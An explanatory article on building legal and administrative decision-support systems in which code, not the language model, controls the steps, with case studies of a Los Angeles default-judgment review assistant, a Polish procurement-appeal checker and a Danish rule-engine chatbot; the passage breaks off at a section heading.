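# Language models inside fixed decision flows for legal and administrative decision support

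## What does it mean for code, and not the language model, to run a legal pipeline?

Legal and administrative decision-support systems are programs that help officials check a case file against legal requirements. Much of that work is finding a fact in the file and comparing it with a rule. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now find the facts because they can process ordinary prose. Some developers let the model run the whole review. Others write the order of the steps, the branches and the legal rules in ordinary code, which calls the model only to read documents and report what it finds.

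Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run, including its branches, its loops and the points where it stops. In a fixed flow, programmers write all of this in advance, and the language model cannot change it while the program is processing a case. In an agent, the model chooses the next step, which tools to use and when to stop.

### Three jobs in one small case

Suppose a tribunal's rules require an appeal to reach the registry, the office that takes in the tribunal's papers, within 30 days of notification of the decision. The registry's database lists 4 May 2026 as the date of notification. The case file contains an appeal letter that its author dated 1 June and the registry stamped on 5 June. Was the appeal in time?

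A clerk who checks whether an appeal was filed on time does three jobs, probably without noticing that they are separate. The clerk decides what to do next, such as opening the file, looking for the letter, or ending the search after finding the stamp. The clerk also reads the documents. Finally, the clerk applies the rule to find that 30 days from 4 May end on 3 June, so the appeal came two days late.

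The case is invented, but the check is routine. A Swiss judgment translated in *One Law, Many Languages* (2023), a multilingual benchmark for legal reasoning, includes the same check. The court held that an appeal of 21 October 2016 was in time, because notification had taken place on 21 September and the law allowed 30 days. The appeal came on the last possible day and would have been late if the law had counted the day of notification, so even counting days involves a legal rule that somebody has to get right.

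### What a language model does, and why its answers vary

A large language model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. This is roughly the definition in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers judges in England and Wales. The model builds an answer by repeating this prediction. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary therefore advises judges to treat a public chatbot's output as the most likely combination of words, which is "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

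Ordinary program steps are deterministic. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write such a step as s′ = f(s, x), meaning that the same state s and input x always lead to the same next state s′. A call to a language model doesn't guarantee this. One reason is that the software is usually designed to pick each word at random from the likely candidates, giving more weight to the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable word.

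Even at a temperature of zero, a model can produce different texts from the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which an open model received one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 words or word-parts. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because of traffic on the server. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digits, which occasionally changes the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. When Thinking Machines ran software that removes the dependence on batch size,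 all 1,000 texts were identical, but in a separate speed test such software took 42 to 55 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

Queens is in New York City, so both versions were true. Mandl and colleagues, who write about software development, argue that a comparison of two runs should start with which differences affect later steps, not with whether the text is the same. They write π(y) for the part of an answer y that the next step uses, and treat two answers y and y′ as equivalent when π(y) = π(y′). In the appeal case, the next step uses only a date, so "Stamped on 5 June" and "the registry received it on June 5" are equivalent, while "1 June" is a different answer.

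*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the substance of a model's answer changes when the same question is repeated. Each of 30 questions asked whether a contract supported, contradicted or did not mention a given statement, and each model received every question twelve times in identical form. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer every time on all 30 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 on 29 and GPT-5.6 Terra on 24. On five of the questions, Gemini's consistent answer was wrong.

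Older models did worse on a harder task. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three leading models of the day each of 500 questions 20 times. The questions came from appeals on which the judges had split. Depending on the model, the choice of winner changed between runs on 10.6% to 50.4% of the questions. These questions required weighing arguments, whereas Zhang and colleagues asked about the content of a contract, so the gap between the two results is a poor measure of how much models have improved.

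Answers can also shift because the provider changes something. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4's score on one set of insurance questions rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, under the same model name. The paper comes from Aethis, a company with its own rule-based product.

### The chatbot and the agent

A language model has no information about a particular case file until a program passes it the text. The program usually does this through retrieval, searching a set of documents for passages that bear on a question and giving them to the model. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes how the standard chatbot with document search works. The program indexes the documents by numerical representations of their text and appends the search results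 to the user's question. The model then writes an answer from the combined text.

A clerk could ask such a chatbot whether the appeal was in time. Code would run one search and call the model once. In a single response, the model would pick out the dates, take the 30-day limit from a retrieved passage or from its training, count the days and state a result. The clerk would then choose what to ask next.

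An agent has more freedom to choose its steps. The developer gives it a goal and some tools, perhaps a document search, a calendar and access to the registry's database. It might open the letter first, then look for proof of delivery, then check for public holidays, and stop when the model decides it has enough information. On another run it might skip the holiday check. The model also decides whether to use a calculator to count the days.

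Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, illustrate the difference with a program that must fetch eight web pages, summarize each and write a report. If the model runs the loop, it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. If code runs the loop, three lines visit every page once, and the model only writes the summaries. The example does not measure how often such errors occur.

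*Building effective agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, makes a similar distinction between agents and "workflows", in which models and tools run along "predefined code paths". A fixed flow is a strict kind of workflow, because Anthropic's term also covers designs in which a central model breaks the task into parts as it goes, which a fixed flow does not allow. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary also uses terms loosely, defining an AI agent as software that takes in information about its environment and acts to achieve its goals, without specifying what chooses the steps.

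### The same case in a fixed flow

A fixed flow consists of nodes, each one a step with defined inputs and a defined form of output. For the late appeal, five would do:

1. Code takes the notification date, 4 May, from the registry's database and runs a search that the programmers wrote in advance, for pages that carry the registry's stamp.
2. The model receives those pages and one question: on what date did the registry receive the appeal? It returns a finding, which here consists of the date and the words on the page that support it.
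3. Code checks that the finding has the right form. If the date is missing, the case goes to a clerk.
4. Code adds 30 days to 4 May, gets 3 June, and compares that with 5 June.
5. Code raises a flag, a notice to a human reviewer that the appeal seems to be late, with the quoted stamp attached. The reviewer looks at the page and decides.

As it runs, the program can store a trace: which steps ran, what each received and what each returned.

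The check in step 3 uses a schema, a fixed template of field names, types and permitted values that the model's output must match. Here the schema might require a date of receipt, which must be a calendar date, and a quotation. Zhang and colleagues used such a template in their contract test. They counted a response as valid only if it contained exactly the question numbers they had requested, each with one of three permitted labels, and they counted invalid responses as errors. A schema lets code use the answer without interpreting a sentence. However, it checks only the answer's form, so it would accept either 1 June or 5 June, whichever was correct.

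The model still has some influence on the path, since a finding without a date sends the case down a different branch from a finding with one. But the programmers wrote both branches, and the model cannot add another. Qi and colleagues favor a looser arrangement, in which code may prompt the model for the next stage and the model's judgments can trigger further work. Their design is somewhere between a fixed flow and an agent.

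| Job | Chatbot with document search | Agent | Fixed flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next step | Code searches once; the user picks the next question | Model | Code |
| Reading the documents | Model | Model | Model |
| Applying the rule | Model | Model, or a tool it chooses to call | Code |

The model reads in all three designs. In the appeal case, a person also decides what follows from the result and may have to judge whether the appellant had a "reasonable" excuse, since no programmer can fully specify in advance which excuses are reasonable. Real systems follow this pattern, including the Default Assistant, which Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues designed with judges and attorneys of the Los Angeles Superior Court (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

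### Law as code before language models

People were writing law as program logic decades before language models existed. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. Each rule had the form "A if B and C", which the programming language Prolog can execute. The rule for the act's first provision, simplified, was that a person acquires citizenship on a given date if they were born in the United Kingdom on that date, the act was in force by then, and one of their parents qualified at the time.

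To determine whether Peter was a British citizen, the program worked backwards from that conclusion to its conditions, and from those to further conditions, until it reached a fact that no rule could supply, and then prompted the user for it. The user could type "why" to see which rule lay behind the question, and "how" to see the derivation of an answer. By December 1983, about 150 rules were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. Sergot and colleagues estimated that the whole act would take about 500. They left vague terms such as "good character" undefined and let the program answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

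So in 1983, software already chose the next step and applied the rule. The user did the reading, and had to know where Peter's father was born and type it in.

The Imperial College group behind this work went on to work on parts of immigration law, industrial grants and a company's pension rules. Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming Workshop at the ICLP 94 Conference*, calls the group's projects the first and best known of their kind and lists mostly European successors, including Esplex in Florence. But Sergot and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to reason about law with rules, a program for American corporate tax law called TAXMAN.

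These programs resembled the expert systems of the period, which applied rules that developers had learned by interviewing specialists at length. Sergot and colleagues thought that legislation largely removed the need for interviews because its rules were already written down. Two months of a student's time for 50 pages does seem like little work, but changing the rules was harder. A later section of the act allowed a child to become legitimate when the parents married, so "is a parent of" had to become "is a parent of, on a given date" in every rule that used the phrase. Sergot and colleagues admitted that, with hundreds of rules in place, it was largely a matter of luck whether a small change was easy or forced a major rewrite.

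Chalkidis and colleagues say such systems failed to spread because of the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". They say that turning statutes into formal code took immense manual effort, and that the results tended to break on ambiguous input or cases nobody had modeled. One co-author works for DCR Solutions, which sells a tool for writing rules of this kind, but the complaint is an old one in the field.

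Language models can now do reading that people always had to do. As Simpson and colleagues point out, they can read the same nationality act and explain it in plain English. They can also read the letters, forms and stamps in a case file. Aethis uses models to draft rules from the statute before any case arrives, and software called a rule engine then applies the coded rules to the facts of each case. In the appeal example, people write the rule and the model reads the case file.

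### Reliability, auditability and flexibility

The choice among these designs affects reliability, auditability and flexibility. Reliability is the degree to which a system gives the correct result and repeats it when given the same case again. Auditability is how well someone who was not involved can later establish which steps ran, on what material, and why the result followed. Mandl and colleagues note that this does not require the model to produce the same text again, provided that the record explains how the result came about and why the process accepted it. Flexibility is how well a system handles a case that its designers did not foresee, such as an appeal file in which the registry's stamp is illegible and a courier's receipt is the only evidence of the date.

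## How is such a pipeline built, and how well does one work?

The Default Assistant, the Los Angeles system mentioned above, checks lawsuits over old consumer debts. When a borrower stops paying, the original lender may write the debt off as a loss, or "charge it off", and sell it to a firm called a debt buyer, which may try to collect it or sell it again. Debt buyers file a significant share of debt lawsuits, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026), and borrowers may not recognize the name of the company suing them.

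If the borrower does not respond, the debt buyer can ask the court for a default judgment. *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice*, from the project's funder, Stanford Impact Labs, defines this as "an automatic loss when a party fails to take any action".

In California, a defendant who does not respond should not automatically lose when the plaintiff is a debt buyer. The Fair Debt Buying Practices Act, which took effect in January 2014, requires the debt buyer to submit certain documents before it can win by default (Judicial Council of California, 2017). If the debt buyer has not complied, the court "shall not enter a default judgment" and may dismiss the case (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The court therefore has to look for defects itself, because the defendant is not there to point them out.

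Worledge and colleagues report that defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, and that the court sends as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment to its staff for manual review each year. The average file in their sample had about 55 pages. From the number of requests and the attorney hours available, they estimate that the court's research attorneys spend four minutes on each case, checking over a dozen legal points. A member of the Stanford team said in Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* that the same check took the team more than 30 minutes per case by hand. Even so, Stanford's Rhode Center, which runs the project with the university's Legal Design Lab, calls the court a national leader for having staff do these checks at all.

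### The seven requirements

Worledge and colleagues worked with the court's judges and research attorneys to list what the court checked in debt buyers' cases as of September 2025. They arrived at seven requirements:

1. Request-complaint consistency: the request for judgment asks for no more damages or interest than the complaint, the document that opened the lawsuit. It includes attorney fees or costs only if the complaint did.
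2. Agreement to the debt: the complaint includes a copy of the contract, or a monthly statement that records a purchase, a last payment or a balance transfer.
3. Sworn declaration: someone with personal knowledge of the business records has signed a declaration under penalty of perjury.
4. Charge-off balance: the complaint states how much the borrower owed at charge-off, and evidence in a sworn declaration supports the amount.
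5. Last payment date and statute of limitations: the complaint states when the borrower last paid, evidence in a sworn declaration supports the date, and the plaintiff sued within four years of it.
6. Debtor address: the complaint states the borrower's name and last known address from the creditor that charged off the debt, and evidence in a sworn declaration supports the address.
7. Chain of title: the complaint names every firm that bought the debt after charge-off, with addresses, and evidence in a sworn declaration supports the chain of ownership.

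In each of the last four, the complaint has to make a claim and a second document has to back it up. This comes from the statute, which requires business records "authenticated through a sworn declaration" (Justia, *2020 California Code*, 2020). Most of the work is finding the two passages and comparing them.

That makes the task fairly easy to hand to software. Karin Schwartz, a California judge who was not part of the project, argues this in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026). She points out that much of default review consists of structured questions, such as whether a required document is present and whether the amount requested matches the amount in the notice to the defendant. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who co-leads the Stanford project, has encouraged developers to build tools that do not depend on complex legal reasoning, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing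 AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025).

### From a scanned page to a finding

One of the assistant's questions is whether the complaint gives the date of the borrower's last payment. In an example from the paper, the assistant answered "Satisfied", gave the date as 4 December 2022, and quoted the sentence from page 2 that contains it. The language model does only some of the several steps needed to produce that answer.

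The court's files are PDFs. Some contain text and others only images of pages, so the first step is optical character recognition, which turns images of letters into text. The team tried several products, inspected their results on ten representative cases and chose Microsoft's Azure AI Document Intelligence. It preserves tables and headings, which are needed to identify a number in an account statement as a balance.

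Next, code splits the text into one chunk per page. Developers often use fixed-length chunks, which can separate a table from its heading. Splitting at page breaks avoids most of these separations and gives the reviewer a page to open.

The third step is the search. Like the standard chatbot, the program represents text as numbers and fetches the pages whose numbers are closest to those of the query. The team wrote a query by hand for every node, and the program fetches four or ten pages depending on the requirement. In the 20 cases Worledge and colleagues used to develop the system, the search rarely missed a relevant page.

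The program now calls a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for the first time. The model receives the retrieved pages, the requirement and a few worked examples, and its first task is to copy out the passages and tables that someone would need to judge the requirement.

Code then searches the case file for each quote, ignoring differences in spacing and allowing small differences in wording. For a table, it searches for the values. If it finds a match, it replaces the model's version with the exact text from the file. Otherwise, it discards the quote, so a sentence the model made up should not reach the next step.

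Finally, the program calls the model a second time with the remaining quotes and tables. The model returns "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and a short explanation that cites them. On the reviewer's screen, each citation links to its page in the original PDF, with the passage highlighted where possible.

The order of these steps is the most distinctive part of the design. Many systems write the answer and its citations together, and others write the answer first and then look for sources. In both cases, the model may already have made a claim that no document supports by the time it cites a source. Worledge and colleagues cite Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), who found fewer unsupported claims when a system selects the evidence before it writes.

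The quote check confirms only that the quoted words are in the file. A real quotation about the wrong account would pass. So would a misread digit on a scanned page, because the code can search only the text that character recognition produced. Someone who opens the highlighted page could notice either mistake.

The model also does more in the Default Assistant than in the late appeal example, where it only read a date off a stamp and code did the rest. Here it decides whether the quotes satisfy each part of a requirement. Code controls the order of the steps, the searches and the check on quotes, and a person makes the final decision.

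### How the nodes fit together

The program repeats this cycle of search, quotation and finding many times per case. Each of the seven requirements has sub-requirements, each with its own node. One sub-requirement concerns the date in the complaint. The same requirement also depends on whether the evidence supports that date and whether the lawsuit was filed within four years of it.

Some nodes need the results of others. The first nodes gather general information about the case, such as the account number and the creditor that charged off the debt. A later node needs to know which company that was to check the address "from the charge-off creditor". The team built this structure with LangGraph, a software library in which developers declare which nodes depend on which. The library runs a node once the results it needs are ready, and it runs independent nodes at the same time. If the model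 identifies the wrong creditor at the start, the error carries over to every node that uses the name.

A requirement is satisfied only if all of its sub-requirements are, as the law demands. If the complaint states a payment date and the lawsuit was filed on time, but nothing in the declaration supports the date, the whole requirement is "Not Satisfied" and the assistant raises a flag. One mistaken "Not Satisfied" is therefore enough to cause a false flag, and the risk grows with the number of checks.

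The assistant also flags a requirement when it finds too little evidence for it, so a failed search will tend to send a sound filing to a human for review. Worledge and colleagues applied the same principle when they measured the assistant's accuracy. The assistant can give only two answers, but the law students who labeled the test cases by hand could also choose "Unclear". The team counted "Unclear" as "Not Satisfied", reasoning that the assistant should flag any case that needs further scrutiny. This choice made little difference, because the students used the label for only 11 of 8,400 answers.

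A fixed design treats every case alike, so a fault in the design can affect all of them. If the query for one node is badly worded, the program will run the same bad search on thousands of files. Schwartz warns that an error built into a court-wide tool can recur "far more consistently than a mistake made by a single judge". The team tested and revised its queries on the 20 development cases and kept the other cases for the evaluation.

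### What the audit found in past judgments

The team needed correct answers to test the pipeline against. A lawyer on the team trained law students to apply detailed written guidelines to 188 debt-buyer cases from 2023 and 2024, all of which had ended in default judgment. Three students labeled each case independently, and the majority label counted as correct. The students spent an average of 14 minutes per case. The team could not use the court's past decisions because the people who made them had four minutes per case.

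In 4% of the cases, the team found a defect that should have prevented the judgment entirely: the debt was too old, the file had no valid declaration, or nothing proved the chain of title. In 10%, the plaintiff had requested more than the complaint allowed, so the court should have reduced the amount. In 32%, there were errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before getting a judgment, such as a missing address. These are minimum figures because the team did not count "Unclear" as an error here.

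Only about half of the cases can be used to test whether the court caught the most serious defects. These cases were drawn at random from requests for default judgment, so they could have included rejections. The court had granted all of these requests, including six with defects that should have blocked the judgment.

Worledge and colleagues conclude that Los Angeles alone may issue over a thousand erroneous judgments of this kind each year. That is plausible, since 4% of 30,000 is 1,200. But the 4% rate comes from only seven or eight cases out of 188, so the true number could easily be half or double that estimate. Pew Charitable Trusts also cites research from California, Connecticut and Minnesota suggesting that courts may not be examining debt buyers' documents thoroughly, even where the law requires the documents.

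The students' labels are not perfect either. Before the majority vote, they agreed in 88% of cases on the last payment date and the statute of limitations, and in 90% or more on everything else. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.50 for the charge-off balance to 0.77 for the debtor's address. Researchers usually describe these values as moderate to substantial agreement. So when the assistant differs from the label on a payment date, the label may sometimes be wrong.

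### The trial with 66 law students

The team then tested whether the assistant helps people do the review. It recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's research attorneys. It randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases on a website that showed the requirements, the case files and a ten-minute countdown. The only difference was that the assisted group also saw the assistant's recommendations and citations. If time ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied.

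The comparison covers 204 reviews in each group. Students with the assistant were right about a requirement 5.3 percentage points more often than unaided students, whose accuracy was about 88%, a relative improvement of 6.0%. They also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement, or about a minute and a half less per case with seven requirements. Both differences were statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, has slightly different numbers for the same trial (a gain of 4.9 points, or 5.6%) because it includes some cases that the team later removed.

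The table shows the share of correct answers for each requirement and how many of the real defects the students caught. The defect counts are calculated from the percentages that Worledge and colleagues report.

| Requirement | Unaided students | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Defects caught, unaided | Defects caught, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and statute of limitations | 78% | 87% | 88% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
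| Charge-off balance | 86% | 94% | 95% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Debtor address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Chain of title | 88% | 92% | 93% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | no defects | no defects |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | no defects | no defects |
| Request-complaint consistency | 90% | 93% | 91% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

Accuracy gains were statistically significant only for the first three rows. Those three requirements and the sworn declaration also had the largest time savings, 30% to 34%. For all four, a reviewer must search many pages for a specific fact, and checking a quote is quicker than finding one. The assistant saved less time on the chain of title, which takes more reasoning, and hardly any on the agreement to the debt, where the reviewer already knows where to look.

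On six of the seven requirements, students using the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone. This suggests that they corrected some of its mistakes, although Worledge and colleagues have not shown the difference to be statistically significant. Students sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's errors. On the seventh requirement, consistency between request and complaint, the assistant alone scored 93% and students using it scored 91%, so they would have done better, on average, to accept all its recommendations.

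### Did the assistant help students catch bad filings?

Accuracy is a weak measure when defects are rare. Each group had to give 1,428 answers, across 204 reviews of seven requirements each, and the right answer was "Not Satisfied" for only 89 of them. Someone who approved everything would have missed every defective case and still been right 93.8% of the time, about as often as the students with the assistant.

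Two other measures separate a careful reviewer from a lazy one. Recall is the share of real defects a reviewer catches, so a reviewer who approves everything has a recall of zero. Precision is the share of a reviewer's rejections that are correct.

Adding up the table, unaided students caught 67 of the 89 defects and students with the assistant caught 75. That is a modest gain, and it rests on very little. Six of the eight extra catches concern the consistency between request and complaint, and Worledge and colleagues note that this difference comes from only one or two cases. (Several students could review the same case, so one case can appear in the counts more than once.)

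Recall for the debtor's address fell from 68% to 63%. The drop amounts to a single review, so it is not evidence that the assistant makes people worse at this. The earlier version shows a larger drop on the address, from 75% to 67%, and a drop on the charge-off balance from 82% to 76%. After the team revised the set of cases, the charge-off balance showed a small gain instead. The trial is too small to settle such a result, because removing a few cases can change its direction.

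The most serious defects were also the rarest. In reviews of cases that the court should have rejected outright, unaided students rejected 8 of 11 and students with the assistant rejected 9 of 11. Both groups missed half of the defects in the chain of title.

Precision improved much more clearly. It rose from 30% to 57% for the charge-off balance and from 41% to 57% for the last payment date. Students wrongly rejected requirements about 140 times without the assistant and about 75 times with it. Roughly nine-tenths of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the drop in wrong rejections. Some precision figures were still low. When students with the assistant rejected a chain of title, they were wrong about four times out of five.

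Reducing mistaken rejections spares plaintiffs from correcting filings that were fine and the court from reading them twice. But it does not help defendants who face invalid judgments, and the court's staff probably make few mistaken rejections, since they reject very few requests. To improve the court's decisions, the assistant would mainly have to catch more defects, and the trial's evidence is weakest on that point.

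Worledge and colleagues suspect that the trial understates this benefit. Their unaided students were unusually strict. They had ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, which is not part of the court's standard procedure. A tool can add little for people who already catch most defects. Attorneys with four minutes per case miss more, so the assistant could help them more. The argument is reasonable, but the trial did not test it. The checklist might also bring part of the improvement without any AI.

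### Where the 53% and 33% come from

Other sources quote much larger improvements for the same trial. The Pew Charitable Trusts writes that review with AI support "can reduce errors by 53% and time spent by 33%", and Stanford Law School's website reprints that sentence in its summary of the article. Both numbers come from the earlier version of the paper, and each is the best statistically significant result for a single requirement. Errors fell by 53% on the charge-off balance, and time fell by 33% on the last payment date. In the later version, these best results are 62% and 34%.

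The average time saving was 25.9%. A 6.0% gain in accuracy can't be compared directly with a 53% cut in errors, because when errors are already few, a small gain in accuracy removes a large share of them. If accuracy rises from 88% to 94%, for example, errors fall by half, from 12% to 6%. On the later version's figures, the average cut in errors was about 45%, so the 53% exaggerates the average effect, but by less than comparing it with 6% would suggest.

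### Does the defendant's name matter?

A system that reads names might treat people differently because of them. To test this, Worledge and colleagues ran each of 155 cases eight times, once for every combination of race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White) and gender (female or male). In each run, they replaced the defendant's name throughout the file with one that Americans tend to associate with that race and gender.

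The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than 0.8 percentage points between any two groups in the comparison. The team also ran a test designed to show similarity, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, and found that any gap was smaller than two points. Worledge and colleagues think that the factual nature of the questions leaves little room for bias. The team has so far tested only names, although an address or a pattern of purchases can also hint at a person's background. It also tested the assistant alone, without the people who would use it.

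### From the trial to the court

The trial leaves several questions that only real use can answer. Court staff often have months of experience and have handled hundreds of cases, so they may use the recommendations better than students do, or need them less. Four hours is also too short to show whether reviewers would stop opening the cited pages after months of mostly correct recommendations. A newer model than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, might read the files more accurately, but it would need its own test.

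The requirements are also changing as the court refines its criteria, and several judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which limit the use of second-hand statements as evidence. The team built the assistant so that developers can add, edit or remove a requirement with little effect on the others. But Worledge and colleagues admit that putting a court's practice into software makes the practice harder to change, which they describe as an open problem.

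Field testing has been slow to start. In July 2025, Stanford Law School reported that the team hoped to start a pilot by the end of that year. In the later version of their paper, from mid-2026, Worledge and colleagues were still planning a year-long study with the court to measure the assistant's long-term effects in debt collection cases. In August 2026, Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) announced new funding from a program that supports projects for up to three years. It described the team as "piloting and evaluating" the assistant but gave no results.

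In a separate pilot, the same court has been testing an AI product from the company Learned Hand since February 2026 that can draft orders and write research memos, according to a CalMatters story on the Pulitzer Center's website. The results of the student trial do not apply to that product, which does a different job.

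## How much of the decision should be left to the model?

The Default Assistant leaves more of the decision to the model than the late appeal example does, and other developers have divided the work between model and code differently. The table applies five options to the late appeal.

| Option | What the model would do | What code would do | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reports facts | Find the date on the registry's stamp | Count 30 days and compare the dates | The model reads 3 June instead of 5 June |
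| The model converses | Turn the appellant's typed reply into a date | Choose each question and apply the rule | The model misunderstands the reply |
| The model writes the rules in advance | Draft the 30-day rule once, from the statute | Apply the rule in every case | The draft counts the day of notification, so every deadline is a day early |
| The model scores the case | Rate the appeal's compliance from 0 to 1 | Compare the score with a threshold | The model gives a late appeal a passing score |
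| The model judges each requirement | Answer "satisfied" or "not satisfied" | Choose the next requirement | The model accepts a weak excuse as "reasonable" |

Real systems rarely fit one row exactly.

### Reporting facts: Polish procurement appeals

In Poland, companies can appeal to the National Appeal Chamber to challenge how a public authority awards a contract. The Chamber's members have to pass an exam, and Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on it in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment from a description of a case. They must first check the formal requirements, such as whether the appeal was on time and whether the appellant paid the right fee. The team built a separate pipeline for these checks.

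The pipeline asks the model a list of questions, and the model answers in a schema. Most of the questions ask for facts: when the appellant filed the appeal, when and where the contract notice appeared, how much the appellant paid, and whether the contracting authority received a copy. Code then calculates the deadline under the Polish Civil Code's rules for counting time. It also assembles the formal part of the judgment from sentences the team wrote in advance for each combination of answers.

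Two of the questions require the model to apply law. One asks when the time for appealing started to run and how many days or months the appellant had. The model answers it using a simplified version of Article 515 of the Public Procurement Law in the prompt. The other asks what fee the appellant should have paid. Code puts the right price list into the prompt, but the model still has to decide what kind of contract it is. For example, if the notice appeared in the national bulletin, the fee is 7,500 zlotys for supplies and services and 10,000 for construction works.

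Code calculates the deadline, but the model supplies the start date, which is a legal conclusion. If that date is wrong, the deadline will be wrong even if the code counts correctly.

Karp and colleagues tested the pipeline on 101 cases that a researcher had checked by hand. GPT-4.1 did best of the four models, with an average accuracy of 98.6% on yes-or-no questions and 98.1% on the others. All four models gave the correct filing and publication dates, which they only had to read, in every case, but each got the start date wrong at least once. GPT-4.1 got three start dates wrong, and Bielik, a small Polish model, got eight wrong. GPT-4.1 also gave the wrong expected fee in four cases. These error counts are small, however, and GPT-4.1 also made two mistakes about the fee actually paid, which is a plain fact.

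Only about four of the 101 appeals were late, so a program that accepted every appeal would have been right about deadlines 96% of the time. Karp and colleagues report results for each question separately, so it is unclear how many of the late appeals the pipeline caught. GPT-4.1's mistakes about start dates and time limits could have affected up to five deadlines, which is more than the number of late appeals. Karp and colleagues conclude that leading models can do the formal check if a person reviews the results.

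Two design details would matter in a real registry. Under the schema's instructions, the start date "cannot be empty", so the model must give a date even when the description is unclear, whereas in the late appeal example a missing date sends the case to a clerk. The pipeline also treats a formal requirement as met if the description doesn't mention it. That makes sense in an exam, where the description includes whatever matters, but in a registry it would let incomplete appeals through. The Default Assistant instead flags missing evidence.

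The same models did far worse when they had to write the judgment. The pass mark was 50 out of 100, and the official jury's scores were 37 for GPT-4.1, 30 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 8 for Bielik. None got any points for its use of legal provisions. All three models date from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but they do show that near-perfect answers about dates and fees are no evidence that a model can decide the case.

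### Conversing: Danish student grants

Chalkidis and colleagues give the model a smaller role. In their design, a rule engine runs a conversation with a citizen, and the model translates the citizen's replies into values the engine can use.

The rules take the form of a dynamic condition response (DCR) graph. It specifies only what is forbidden or required at each point and allows everything else, as legislation often does. A case can therefore follow different paths within the rules, whereas a flow chart prescribes a sequence of steps.

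Chalkidis and colleagues illustrate this with the official Danish guideline on supplementary grants for students with disabilities. According to page 14 of 21, the agency may ask an applicant for more information and must then set a deadline. The applicant may ask for more time. If the applicant does not respond, the agency will decide on the information it has, which often means a rejection.

The graph for this passage contains five actions. The case manager can ask for medical information and set a deadline. The applicant can send the information or ask for an extension. The fifth action, the expiry of the deadline, is one that the engine carries out itself. Links between the actions determine what must happen first, what becomes an obligation, and what drops out of the process. For each action, the engine records whether it has happened, whether someone still has to do it, and whether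 it is currently part of the process. A case would run like this:

1. At the start, only one action is possible: the case manager asks for medical information.
2. The case manager now has to set a deadline. The applicant can already send the information.
3. The case manager sets the deadline, say 1 October. The applicant now has to send the information by then, and can also ask for an extension. The expiry becomes part of the process, but the engine cannot carry it out before 1 October.
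4. If the applicant sends the information in time, the expiry drops out. It also drops out if the applicant asks for an extension, and the case manager then has to set a deadline again, but may choose the same date.
5. If the applicant does neither, the engine records the expiry on 1 October. The applicant can then no longer send the information or ask for more time.

The model interprets the user's replies but cannot skip any of these obligations or add others. In the team's chatbot, which covers Danish Covid-19 guidance, a user answered the question "Do you live with the infected?" with "No way, it is my neighbor", and the program recorded "No". The program displays its interpretation below each reply so that the user can correct it. If a reply also seems to answer a later question, the program asks the user to confirm that answer before using it.

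The program checks that a value is a date, but it can't check whether it is the date the user meant. The component that interprets replies also gives no confidence score, so the program can't hold back doubtful interpretations.

Even a model that only converses can end up making a small legal decision. Suppose a grant applicant writes, "My doctor is away until the 12th, so you'll get it then." Whether this counts as a request for an extension is partly a legal question. If the model treats the message as a promise to send the information, the engine will record no request and the original deadline will stand.

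The system is a prototype. The working chatbot covers only the Covid-19 guidance, and the team has coded only part of the student-grant guideline. The team plans to test the chatbot on invented cases that case workers have reviewed, because privacy rules prevent it from using real conversations. DCR graphs are more established, and Danish public bodies already use them in case-management systems. But Chalkidis and colleagues say that a graph becomes hard to understand once it has more than 20 to 30 actions. The example needed five actions for two subsections of the guideline.

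### Writing the rules in advance: DACL

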